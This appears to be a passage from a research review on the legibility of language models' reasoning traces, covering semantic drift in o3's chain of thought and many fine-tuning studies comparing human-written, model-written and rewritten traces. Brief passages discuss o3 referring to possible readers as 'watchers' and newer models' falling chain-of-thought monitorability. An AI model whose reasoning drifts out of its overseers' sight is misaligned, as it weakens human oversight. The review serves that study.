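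This evidence makes it unlikely that V3.2's shorthand is an optimised code. The evidence is much weaker for o3, and people who favour the shorthand explanation generally accept that o3's traces are strange in a different way. Imperfect training that rewards brevity could also produce inefficient abbreviations, because it may not reach the shortest wording.

Another explanation is that the odd words are useless by-products. Outcome rewards strengthen every token in a successful trace, so a model that happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning becomes more likely to do both again. Meta observed something like this in its coding model CWM. Gibberish usually led to lower rewards and became less common at first, but it could increase later when a few gibberish traces succeeded and training reinforced them.

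On this view, better training could remove the strange words without any loss of ability. That seems plausible for long runs of repeated words, which are hard to interpret as reasoning. But a token can help even if the model doesn't use its ordinary meaning, because each additional token lets the model do more computation. A passage that makes no sense to people may therefore still be useful. To find out, researchers would have to remove or replace it and measure the effect, and even then the model might do worse only because the edited text is unfamiliar.

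The remaining explanation is semantic drift, in which words keep a function but their meanings gradually move away from ordinary usage. A mild example is o3's use of "watchers" for people who might be reading its trace. Readers can guess that meaning from context, but they might not be able to after many such changes, each building on earlier ones. People's private notes can become unintelligible to others in the same way, without being written in a new language.

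Drift can happen even when the new usage brings no gain, so the premise that departures bring too little gain doesn't rule it out. If two wordings earn exactly the same reward, the penalty formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and their relative probabilities don't change. But a real training run uses a limited number of samples, so one wording may appear in more successful traces by luck, become more likely, and then get further chances to be reinforced. A weak penalty does little to reverse this, particularly if developers keep replacing the reference model.

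Versions of o3 from before its safety training already used unusual terms, and some terms changed their meaning during training for capability. The extreme repetition seems to have appeared mostly afterwards, when OpenAI fine-tuned the model on traces for safety. Drift may therefore explain some of the odd vocabulary, and useless repetition may explain much of the rest. Sceptics reply that a few new technical terms do not amount to a new language. That is a fair objection to the most dramatic descriptions of o3, but a trace full of familiar words with unfamiliar meanings can still mislead a reader.

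### Did laboratories train traces to look readable?

Some people doubt that reinforcement learning normally causes drift, because traces from Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek models mostly look like ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3. If outcome rewards inevitably produced strange language, they argue, more models would use it. They attribute o3's style to something particular about how OpenAI trained it, and think readability depends on details such as the traces a model learns from before reinforcement learning begins.

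The critics answer that these companies may have trained their traces to look readable. DeepSeek did so for R1. Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded the content of traces in its models before Claude 4.5, and that later models still began with fine-tuning on traces from the earlier ones. In some later training episodes, the traces also reached the grading system by accident. For most other models, outsiders don't know what the companies did, so readable traces from those models are weak evidence that readability survives reinforcement learning when developers don't train for it.

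Under this objection, no published trace could count as evidence against drift, because an unreadable trace would be taken as evidence of drift and a readable one only as evidence of hidden training. Training on traces also doesn't always make them more readable. OpenAI's safety fine-tuning apparently made o3's traces more repetitive.

R1-Zero should be informative because DeepSeek gave it no readable examples to imitate and no language reward, but the two sides interpret it differently. Critics of the optimistic view emphasise that DeepSeek found its traces hard enough to read that it undertook a long clean-up. Their opponents reply that even R1-Zero writes far more intelligibly than o3. The researcher Arun Jose scored several models' traces, with higher scores for less legible text, and gave R1-Zero 4.59 and R1 4.30. That gap is small given how much effort DeepSeek put into R1's readability.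 However, some people who have read many of R1's traces find them almost entirely ordinary and doubt R1's score.

A model's readability may also come from an earlier model. If developers fine-tune a new model on traces from its predecessor, the new model can inherit a clear style or a strange one. Wang and colleagues found such an effect with language mixing, using a score that is 0 if every line is in the same language. A version of Llama fine-tuned on R1's traces scored 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the model it was based on. Some of GPT-5's traces resemble o3's and share its odd words, which could mean that GPT-5 learned from them, that the two models share a base model, or that similar training had similar effects. It would therefore be a mistake to count each new OpenAI model as separate evidence of drift.

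To settle whether reinforcement learning keeps reasoning readable, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with the same outcome rewards, put pressure on only some of them to stay readable, and track what their words mean during training. DeepSeek's experiment with a language reward comes closest, and the model trained without that reward became less consistent in its language. But the experiment measured only which language the model used, so it could not show whether English words had changed meaning.

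### Newer models

More recent evidence does not show a steady return to ordinary language. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 coding model, reports tests by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research in which 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops. Both shares are small, and they don't measure how well a person could follow the reasoning.

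Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's later Astra model has substantially lower chain-of-thought monitorability than its predecessors, meaning that its traces are less useful for overseeing what it does. The cause is unclear, but Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with an architectural change that lets the model do more reasoning between written words. In that case, the traces could become less informative even if they remained readable.

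## Are traces written by people easier to learn?

In most fine-tuning experiments, models have learned reasoning better from model-written solutions than from human-written ones, even though base models learn language mostly from human text. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned two models on up to 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Training on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 led to higher accuracy than training on human answers in all ten combinations of model and dataset, although the smallest gap was 0.2 percentage points.

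One of the problems is to find the distance between (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution puts the numbers into the distance formula and gets 17 in a single line. GPT-4's solution first explains the formula, then substitutes the numbers and works through the arithmetic line by line. Anyone who knows a little geometry can follow both, so the comparison tests the effect of human authorship rather than readability.

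The extra detail in GPT-4's solutions doesn't fully explain their advantage. One student, Mistral-7B, reached 20.6% on algebra problems after training on the human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's, which were twice as long. When Ren and colleagues told GPT-4 to work step by step, its solutions became longer still, but the student reached only 23.9%. They think familiarity matters too, because both students assigned higher probability to the models' answers than to the human ones before any training. Training on the human algebra solutions also lowered Mistral's accuracy on primary-school word problems from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 55.3%.

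### Human solutions, right answers and wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues extended the comparison to model-written solutions that end in a wrong answer. Their main test used the MATH competition problems, with 7,500 human solutions for training. Google's Gemma-2-27B attempted each problem 64 times. Where it produced both right and wrong answers, the researchers picked one solution of each kind. They then fine-tuned smaller models on each set of solutions separately.

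They did the same with GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. They also used Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, but this dataset has no human solutions. The table shows the best accuracy each student reached during training.

| Task | Student | Four examples in the prompt, no training | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answers | Model solutions, wrong answers |
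|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40% | 49% | 43% |
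| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6% | – | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | – | 38% | 21% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | – | 34% | 18% |

Training on even solutions with wrong answers helped Gemma and Llama more than training on correct human ones. On MATH, training on thousands of human solutions helped these two models no more than putting four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen was an exception, because the human solutions were the only training set in the table that raised its score. It already solved 53% of the MATH problems without training or examples.

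The human solutions were also less familiar to Gemma-2-2B. Its starting loss on MATH (average surprisal before training) was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for model solutions with right answers and 0.58 for model solutions with wrong answers. So it gave a typical token a probability of about 42% in the human text and 56% or 57% in the model text.

The result for Gemma-2-2B on MATH seems reliable. Over five runs, the model averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong answers and 22.3% with right answers, and the order held for nearly every training setting tried. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its 23% with wrong answers is the highest of several scores on the test problems. The researchers also report average scores, which were slightly lower with wrong answers (15%) than with human solutions (17%). The programming results are consistent but provide little evidence about reasoning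 traces, because the examples contain code without written steps.

A solution can reach a wrong answer even when most of its reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues checked ten of Gemma-2-27B's wrong-answer solutions by hand and found only minor problems in six of them. They also found faulty reasoning in four of ten right-answer solutions. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. In one solution, the model counted the same three combinations three times, missed the other six, and still got the correct total of 9.

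Correctness still matters when the same model writes both sets of traces. On Countdown, training on traces with right answers led to about twice the accuracy of training on traces with wrong ones. Errors probably do more harm on this task because the operations must reach the target exactly.

### The same solution in a model's words

If human solutions are harder to learn because of their wording, rewriting them should help. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B to rewrite the human MATH solutions in its own style while keeping the same logical steps. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Rewriting the human programs also raised accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the student model.

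The larger model's result is some of the best evidence in favour of human reasoning. Gemma-2-9B reached only 34% when trained on Gemma-2-27B's own correct solutions, so the human steps that Gemma-2-27B reworded were better training data than the steps it produced itself. People may be good at choosing the steps but write them in a way that is hard for models to learn from.

The researchers attribute the improvement to familiarity, but rewriting changed familiarity very little. Their measure of it, perplexity (e raised to the average surprisal), fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. Average surprisal therefore fell by about 0.03, while the starting losses for human and model solutions differed by 0.29. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because a perplexity of 3.996 corresponds to a loss of 1.39, not 0.86. For Gemma-2-2B, the rewritten solutions produced half the gain of the model's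 own correct solutions with about a tenth of the change in surprisal.

Rewriting may also have made the solutions clearer. One problem is to find the probability that a random point in a square lies within one unit of the centre. The human solution identifies the relevant circle "by definition" and divides its area by the square's. The rewritten version invites the reader to imagine the circle, explains that it fits inside the square, and mentions the formula for its area. It also ends with a stock sentence giving the final answer, which the test prompt calls for and the human version lacks. The student might have learned from the added explanation, or only learned to present its answer in the expected form.

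Whichever explanation is right, both versions are readable, and the rewritten example is, if anything, easier to follow. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that human authorship makes a solution easy to learn, but not against the idea that readability does. To separate familiarity from clarity, researchers would need to vary how probable the rewritten solutions are to the student without changing how clear they are to people, and vice versa. They would also need to test larger students, since none here had more than 9 billion parameters.

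### How far familiarity explains the difference

Chandra and colleagues also tested how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate in familiar text. They told Gemma-2-27B to write thoroughly flawed solutions with invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed flawed solutions with ones that reached the correct answer, in different proportions, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

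| Training solutions | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model, none deliberately flawed | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model, 25% flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| Model, 50% flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| Model, 75% flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| Model, 100% flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

When a quarter of its solutions were flawed, the model-written set was still about as useful as the human one. When all of them were flawed, training on it gave accuracy 9 points lower than training on the human set and 4 points lower than the untrained model's. Starting loss hardly changed across the mixtures, so it can't be used to tell a sound argument from a nonsensical one in the same style.

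A student's own solutions aren't always the best training material, even though they should be especially familiar to it. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% on MATH after training on its own correct solutions and 23% after training on Gemma-2-27B's. This fits the idea behind the rank-surprisal ratio that a trace can be too familiar to teach much. But the smaller model solved fewer training problems, so it had only 1,295 of its own solutions to learn from, compared with 5,809 from the larger model.

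To make reasoning shorter, *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a reasoning model's own traces with those of a stronger model. The reasoning model wrote traces for 1,000 problems, and the researchers gave a non-reasoning model longer and longer openings of each trace until it could solve the problem. They kept only the first opening that worked, or the whole trace if none did, and trained the reasoning model on the result.

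In one experiment, a model trained with this method scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. When trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%. Each competition has 30 problems, so the differences are equivalent to two problems on the AIME and eight on HMMT. Before training, the model had scored 73.3% and 40.0%, so even training on its own shortened traces lowered its AIME score by 23.3 percentage points.

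The main results in *Hint Tuning* are less favourable to a model's own traces. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 56.4% with its own shortened traces and 51.4% with outside traces from the s1.1 dataset. However, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.7 to 6.3 points higher with the outside traces. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the s1.1 traces, so they may have been familiar to these models. The outside traces were also complete, and training on complete traces may have preserved accuracy better than training on shortened ones.

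### What written solutions leave out

Besides omitting failed attempts, textbook solutions skip steps that readers can fill in. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that a model needs many of these skipped steps. In one of their examples, a human-written geometry solution relies on an angle being acute without explaining why it is.

Researchers collected human solutions to 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning the model directly on these solutions lowered its accuracy. They then showed the model each human solution and asked it to solve the problem in its own words, without skipping anything. The expanded solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

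Expansion has a different problem, because a model that can see the solution may skip to the next known result without deriving it. To discourage this, the researchers used two frozen copies of the student, one that saw the full human solution and one that saw only the solution's intermediate results. Training moved the student's predictions towards those of the first copy and, with a tenth of the weight, away from those of the second. The table shows how often at least one of the model's attempts was correct.

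| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

The model could solve more problems if it had many attempts, but a single attempt was no more likely to succeed. The human content seemed necessary for this gain, because performance fell when the researchers gave the model only the final answer and trained it on its own explanation of how to get there. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expanded solutions also worked less well than their comparison method, so filling in the gaps wasn't enough by itself.

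In a second experiment, Mendes and colleagues trained reasoning models on expanded versions of 669 olympiad proofs from mathematics coach Evan Chen's website. The trained models performed as well as the originals while using about half as many tokens. The researchers think the direct style of the proofs taught the models to avoid going in circles, so leaving out detours may sometimes be useful.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* supports that idea with model-written traces. Researchers at the Korean company NAVER deleted part of the middle of each trace, removing about 20% of all tokens in the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 75.2% on three tests after training on the trimmed traces and 73.5% after training on the full ones. Most of the gain came from the 30 problems of a single AIME, so the safer conclusion is that trimming did no harm. Two smaller student models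 also did slightly better with trimmed traces.

The students learned at least as well from traces with the middle deleted as from complete ones, although the shortened traces are presumably harder to follow. But the deleted part often contained repeated checks and abandoned approaches, whereas a textbook may leave out a step that the argument depends on. Keeping a random selection of steps lowered the average to 70.9%, so it matters which steps are missing.

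Wording also seems to matter. When the NAVER researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 compress the traces while preserving the essential reasoning, the student's average fell to 60.1%. They suggest that compression disrupted the original word patterns and structure. It may also have removed useful steps, since they couldn't precisely control how much Claude cut.

### Long traces written by people

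A fairer test of human authorship would use human traces that include the thinking. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) recruited students, professors and engineers who had taken part in mathematics competitions. The volunteers solved 50 problems and wrote down their thoughts in detail, without imitating the style of reasoning models. The researchers then revised the solutions three times. The second version added labelled phases, including "But wait..." for mistakes and obstacles. The third added simple special cases, a technique the volunteers used with human students. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them in.

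They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. For comparison, they trained it on traces for the same 50 problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model that often switches from Chinese to English, and on thousands of solutions from a model without reasoning training.

| Training traces | Number | Average length in tokens | Accuracy, single attempt | Accuracy, majority vote of 64 |
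|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 examples in the prompt) | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Human, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, second version | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, third version | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Human, fourth version, after editing by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
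| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, shorter traces | 50 | 2,421 | 19.7% | 27.0% |

The human traces hardly helped, and changes meant to make the thinking more explicit didn't improve them. Length can't explain why QwQ's traces worked better, because its shorter traces were shorter than any unedited human version and still led to a score of nearly 20% on single attempts. Typical phrases such as "but wait" can't explain it either, since QwQ's traces worked almost as well without them (18.7%). QwQ's traces worked even when their answers were wrong (21.2%), whereas the human solutions were all correct and hardly helped.

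Traces weren't useful just because a model wrote them, either. Fifty traces from QwQ helped the student much more than nearly 5,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from its own family. Asking the instruct model to add self-checks to its solutions made little difference. The traces that worked came from a model that already reasoned at length, and neither people nor an ordinary model could easily reproduce what made them useful.

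Du and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results with human traces. Several volunteers wrote them, so their style varied, and 50 examples may be too few for a model to learn from such a mix. Accuracy did rise after a model edited the traces, which made their structure more consistent. The volunteers also tended to solve a problem first and then reconstruct their reasoning, sometimes stating a conclusion before its support. The fourth version was meant to correct that, but rearranging a finished solution can't restore ideas the writer never recorded.

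Recordings of people thinking aloud would avoid this problem, because they capture the reasoning as it happens. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, which is very similar to Countdown. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares model traces with 1,346 transcripts of people solving story problems, diagnosing faults and analysing cases. Both teams collected the recordings to study human reasoning rather than to train models, but researchers could use such transcripts to repeat the comparison with QwQ.

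The transcripts would be difficult to train on. In the second collection, their median length is only 326 words, and about 62% end in a wrong answer. The results for QwQ and Gemma suggest that wrong answers alone wouldn't make them useless. A fair comparison would need model traces of similar length and accuracy, and cleaned-up transcripts to show whether hesitations and transcription errors make the originals harder to learn from.

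## Do the traces people find clearest train models best?

In the experiments with human-written solutions, nobody asked people how clear the training traces were. Three researchers at Arizona State University did ask, in two overlapping papers. For their 2025 workshop paper, Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned models on four kinds of trace and had people rate examples of each kind. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) combines that experiment with their earlier comparison of correct and incorrect traces. It is the most direct test so far of version (c) of the claim, that training on readable traces raises accuracy more than training on less readable ones.

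### A question and its rule-built trace

Most of the work uses CoTemp QA, a set of 4,748 questions about things that happened at the same time. Su, Li and colleagues built the questions for *Living in the Moment* (2024) from dated facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each question comes with a list of facts, so the model doesn't have to recall them.

One question is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while employed by Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The nine facts in the list include jobs at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975 and at Bishop's University from 1972 to 1975. Two periods overlap if the later start date is not after the earlier end date. The museum job overlaps because 1965 is not after 1966, while the Bishop's University job doesn't because 1972 is after 1966. The answer is therefore the museum, but two small models answered "Bishop's University" before training.

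A program writes the trace for this question from labels in the dataset. The trace first names the relation between the two periods, which is "during" because the university job falls entirely within the museum job. (The other labels are "equal", "overlap" and "mix", the last for questions that combine several relations.) The trace continues with "I need to use the following facts to answer the question" and repeats the entry about the museum. Because the dataset contains the right relation and fact, the researchers could also check automatically whether a student model's trace was correct.

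### The four kinds of trace and their ratings

The rule-built traces were one of the four kinds. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the second kind, and the researchers kept only the traces that led to a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then turned these traces into the other two kinds, which were summaries of under 100 words and explanations of how R1 had reached its answer.

A question about who else employed Stine Bosse while she worked for TDC shows how the traces differ. R1's trace checks the employers one by one, rules out Paramount Pictures and several others by their dates, and finds that both Tryg and Alka fit. It also includes reasoning about whether two answers are allowed when the question asks for one employer. The summary gives the relevant dates and both names in 54 words. The explanation repeats much of the comparison and adds guesses about why the user wants to know. The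 rule-built trace, at 52 words, contains the label "during" and the two entries for Tryg and Alka.

The student models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing.

For the ratings, the researchers recruited 100 people in the United States, 25 for each kind of trace. (The workshop paper also mentions 125 people in five groups, but describes only four.) Everyone saw the same five questions, with the model's answer and one kind of trace, and rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated the workload of the whole task.

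| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning showed me why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
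| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers call the statements about gaps and given facts measures of "faithfulness", by which they mean agreement with the passage, not with the computation inside the model.

Participants found R1's traces the least clear on every statement, and the rule-built traces the clearest. The ranking by student accuracy after training was nearly the reverse. All of the four students except Qwen3-8B reached their highest accuracy with R1 traces, and the advantage was largest for Llama-3.2-1B. Summaries and explanations generally came next, and rule-built traces did worse than either. Bhambri and colleagues published these accuracies only as a bar chart, without exact figures.

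### What the ratings can support

The published ratings appear to be means, although the workshop paper calls them medians. The median of whole-number ratings is always a whole number or halfway between two, so 4.65 can't be a median. The groups may also not have been quite equal in size. A mean of exactly 25 whole numbers would be a multiple of 0.04, and most of the workload figures are not. All three workload figures for summaries would fit 23 answers, and those for explanations would fit 24.

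More seriously, either the means or the tests for mental demand are probably misreported. The appendix reports no significant difference between R1 traces and summaries (p = 0.055) or explanations (p = 0.21). But R1 traces have a mean of 4.65 on a five-point scale, which leaves room for very few low ratings, so the difference from the other two means, 2.87 and 2.92, should be easy to detect with groups of this size. The published test statistics imply more overlap between the groups than these means allow. The clarity ratings don't have this problem, and R1 traces were rated significantly less clear in every test.

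All the ratings come from the same five questions. More participants would make it clearer how people see these traces, but not whether the traces are typical. One of the five explanations also contradicts the dataset's answer. According to the listed dates, Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau was both Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate while he was a member of Canada's House of Commons. The explanation includes only the first post, because nobody can belong to both chambers at once. That reasoning is sensible, but it probably didn't help participants understand an answer that included both posts.

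The R1 traces were also readable, with clarity ratings between 3.3 and 3.5, slightly above the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore compares clear text with tedious text, and provides little evidence about whether a model could learn from traces that nobody can follow.

### Length, information and order

The four kinds of trace differ in more than clarity. In the Bosse example, R1's trace is several times as long as the rule-built one and includes a check of whether the dates fit for each employer. A student learning to reproduce it practises that comparison nine times on one question. The rule-built trace contains only the result of the search. R1's traces may therefore train models better because they include more of the work, even if their style is a disadvantage.

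Length alone probably doesn't explain why the rule-built traces did worst, since summaries can be just as short. In the Bosse example, the summary and the rule-built trace are almost equally long but differ in content and order. The summary gives the dates of the TDC job first, then those of the other two jobs. The rule-built trace never mentions the TDC dates, and it starts with the relation "during", which a reader can know only after finding the relevant fact and comparing the dates. A person can look ahead on the page, but a model that writes from left to right has to work out the relation before it has written down anything useful.

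The students' own traces fit this explanation. After training on rule-built traces, Qwen3-1.7B's traces had the right relation in 47% of cases and the right fact in 79%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 39% and 79%. However, the relation may just be harder to identify, and only an experiment with the two parts in the opposite order could distinguish between these explanations.

The training set-up may also have affected the comparison. Bhambri and colleagues limited each training example to 1,024 tokens, including the list of facts, so some long R1 traces may have lost their final answers. If so, R1's traces did best despite this disadvantage. The researchers also removed questions that R1 had answered incorrectly, so student models may have seen fewer or easier questions with R1 traces than with rule-built ones.

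A better-controlled experiment changes how a trace is written while keeping most of its information. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) wanted to let companies show users detailed traces while preventing competitors from training good models on them. They had GPT-4o rewrite existing traces, turning self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" into plain statements and moving intermediate conclusions in front of the reasoning that supports them. People often write like this, for instance when they state a lemma before its proof.

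An automatic comparison found a close match in the rewritten traces for 91% of the original passages, compared with 18% in summaries. Most of the 31 survey participants judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But every student model learned less from them. The table shows the student models' average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, programming and science after training on about 17,000 traces.

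| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8% | 63.7% |

Training on rewritten traces instead of the originals lowered the largest student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.2% to 46.9%. Students trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than students trained on fewer original ones.

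Ding and colleagues have a separate explanation for each change. Conclusions that come first require the model to know a result before it has worked it out, as with the relation in the rule-built traces. Their explanation for self-talk depends on how strongly each token pushes on the model during fine-tuning. If the student gives the actual next token a probability of p, the squared size of the push on its output scores is

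Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p,

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the first is the actual next token, the result is 0.02. If the second is, the result is 1.62, or 81 times as much. Words like "Hmm" and "Wait" remained less probable than the average token throughout training, so they had an outsized influence on the student.

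A strong push isn't necessarily useful, though. In the experiment with 50 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, removing phrases like "but wait" made almost no difference. The change of order may therefore have caused most of the harm here, but the main results combine both changes, so they can't show this. The survey also asked about information, not about how easy the traces were to follow. The experiment does show that two readable traces with similar content can differ considerably as training material.

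### Correct traces, incorrect traces and no traces

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the steps in a training trace have to be right. For each question, they made an incorrect version of the rule-built trace, with the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact, but followed it with the correct answer. They trained another set of students on questions and answers without any trace.

They did this for CoTemp QA, MARCO and bAbI. MARCO contains real Bing search queries with passages from web pages, and bAbI contains short artificial stories that test skills such as counting and deduction. In both, the trace names the type of question and then repeats the relevant text.

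| Dataset | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33% | 52.88% | 63.88% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65% | 39.55% | 45.58% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88% | 82.02% | 79.30% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

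The first result is the most surprising: training on incorrect traces gave accuracy 11 points higher than training on correct ones. Bhambri and colleagues emphasised this result in the 2025 preprint and concluded that the correctness of training traces "does not even matter". Over the whole table, however, correct traces did better in four comparisons and incorrect traces in three. Even on CoTemp QA, the larger Llama model did three points better with correct traces, but the test set is small enough that chance could explain the gap.

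On CoTemp QA, all three students did better when trained without traces than with correct ones, so the traces made the task harder, or at least didn't help. Before any fine-tuning, the two small models answered only 6% to 7% of the questions correctly. Training on answers alone raised this to 60% for Qwen3-1.7B. In the tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 53.5% and people scored 89.5%, assuming all four types of question count equally, as they appear to in the table. Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on answers alone, came within seven points of the human score.

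A small model can evidently learn to choose the entry with matching dates internally, so a written trace adds little, and CoTemp QA is a poor test of which traces teach reasoning best. Su and colleagues had already found that prompting models to write out their steps didn't consistently help on these questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. The same objection applies to bAbI, where students without traces were right more than 96% of the time. On MARCO, traces seemed to help Qwen3-1.7B a great deal only because it scored 3.4% without them. A smaller Llama model scored 33.4% without traces, so Qwen's low score probably had some cause other than a lack of reasoning.

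Incorrect traces may also have done so little harm because the task doesn't require intermediate steps. When the trace never supports the answer, a student can lower its training loss by ignoring the trace and taking the answer straight from the passage. It should then perform much like a student trained without traces, and on CoTemp QA the two small models did score about the same with incorrect traces as with none. A student trained on correct traces can lower its loss by relying on the trace, so its own mistakes there can lead to wrong answers.

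The scoring method also makes the gap look larger. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every qualifying item, so naming Tryg but not Alka gets no credit. On F1, a measure that gives partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.6% with correct traces and 76.5% with incorrect ones, a gap of about 6 points compared with 11 under all-or-nothing scoring.

Training on incorrect traces also did not reliably produce students that wrote incorrect facts. According to the automatic check, Llama-3.2-1B named the right fact in 74% of its traces on CoTemp QA after training on incorrect traces, compared with 79% after training on correct ones. Either the check was lenient, or the student failed to learn the errors. Either way, the two groups of students differed less than the labels "correct" and "incorrect" suggest.

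### Does a correct trace make a correct answer more likely?

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the correctness of the students' traces was related to the correctness of their answers. They used a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the two were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. They report two values, 0.34 and 2.93, and write on their project page that the tests "confirm the null hypothesis" that trace and answer correctness are independent.

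A test like this can fail to find a relationship, but it can't prove there isn't one. The researchers also ran it only on students trained on incorrect traces, which had every reason to ignore what they wrote. For students trained on correct traces, the percentages in the preprint are precise enough to recover the original counts:

| Dataset | Student | Right answers after a correct trace | Right answers after an incorrect trace |
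|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 261 of 456 (57%) | 249 of 494 (50%) |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 174 of 361 (48%) | 244 of 589 (41%) |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 25 of 363 (7%) | 238 of 637 (37%) |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 191 (5%) | 327 of 809 (40%) |

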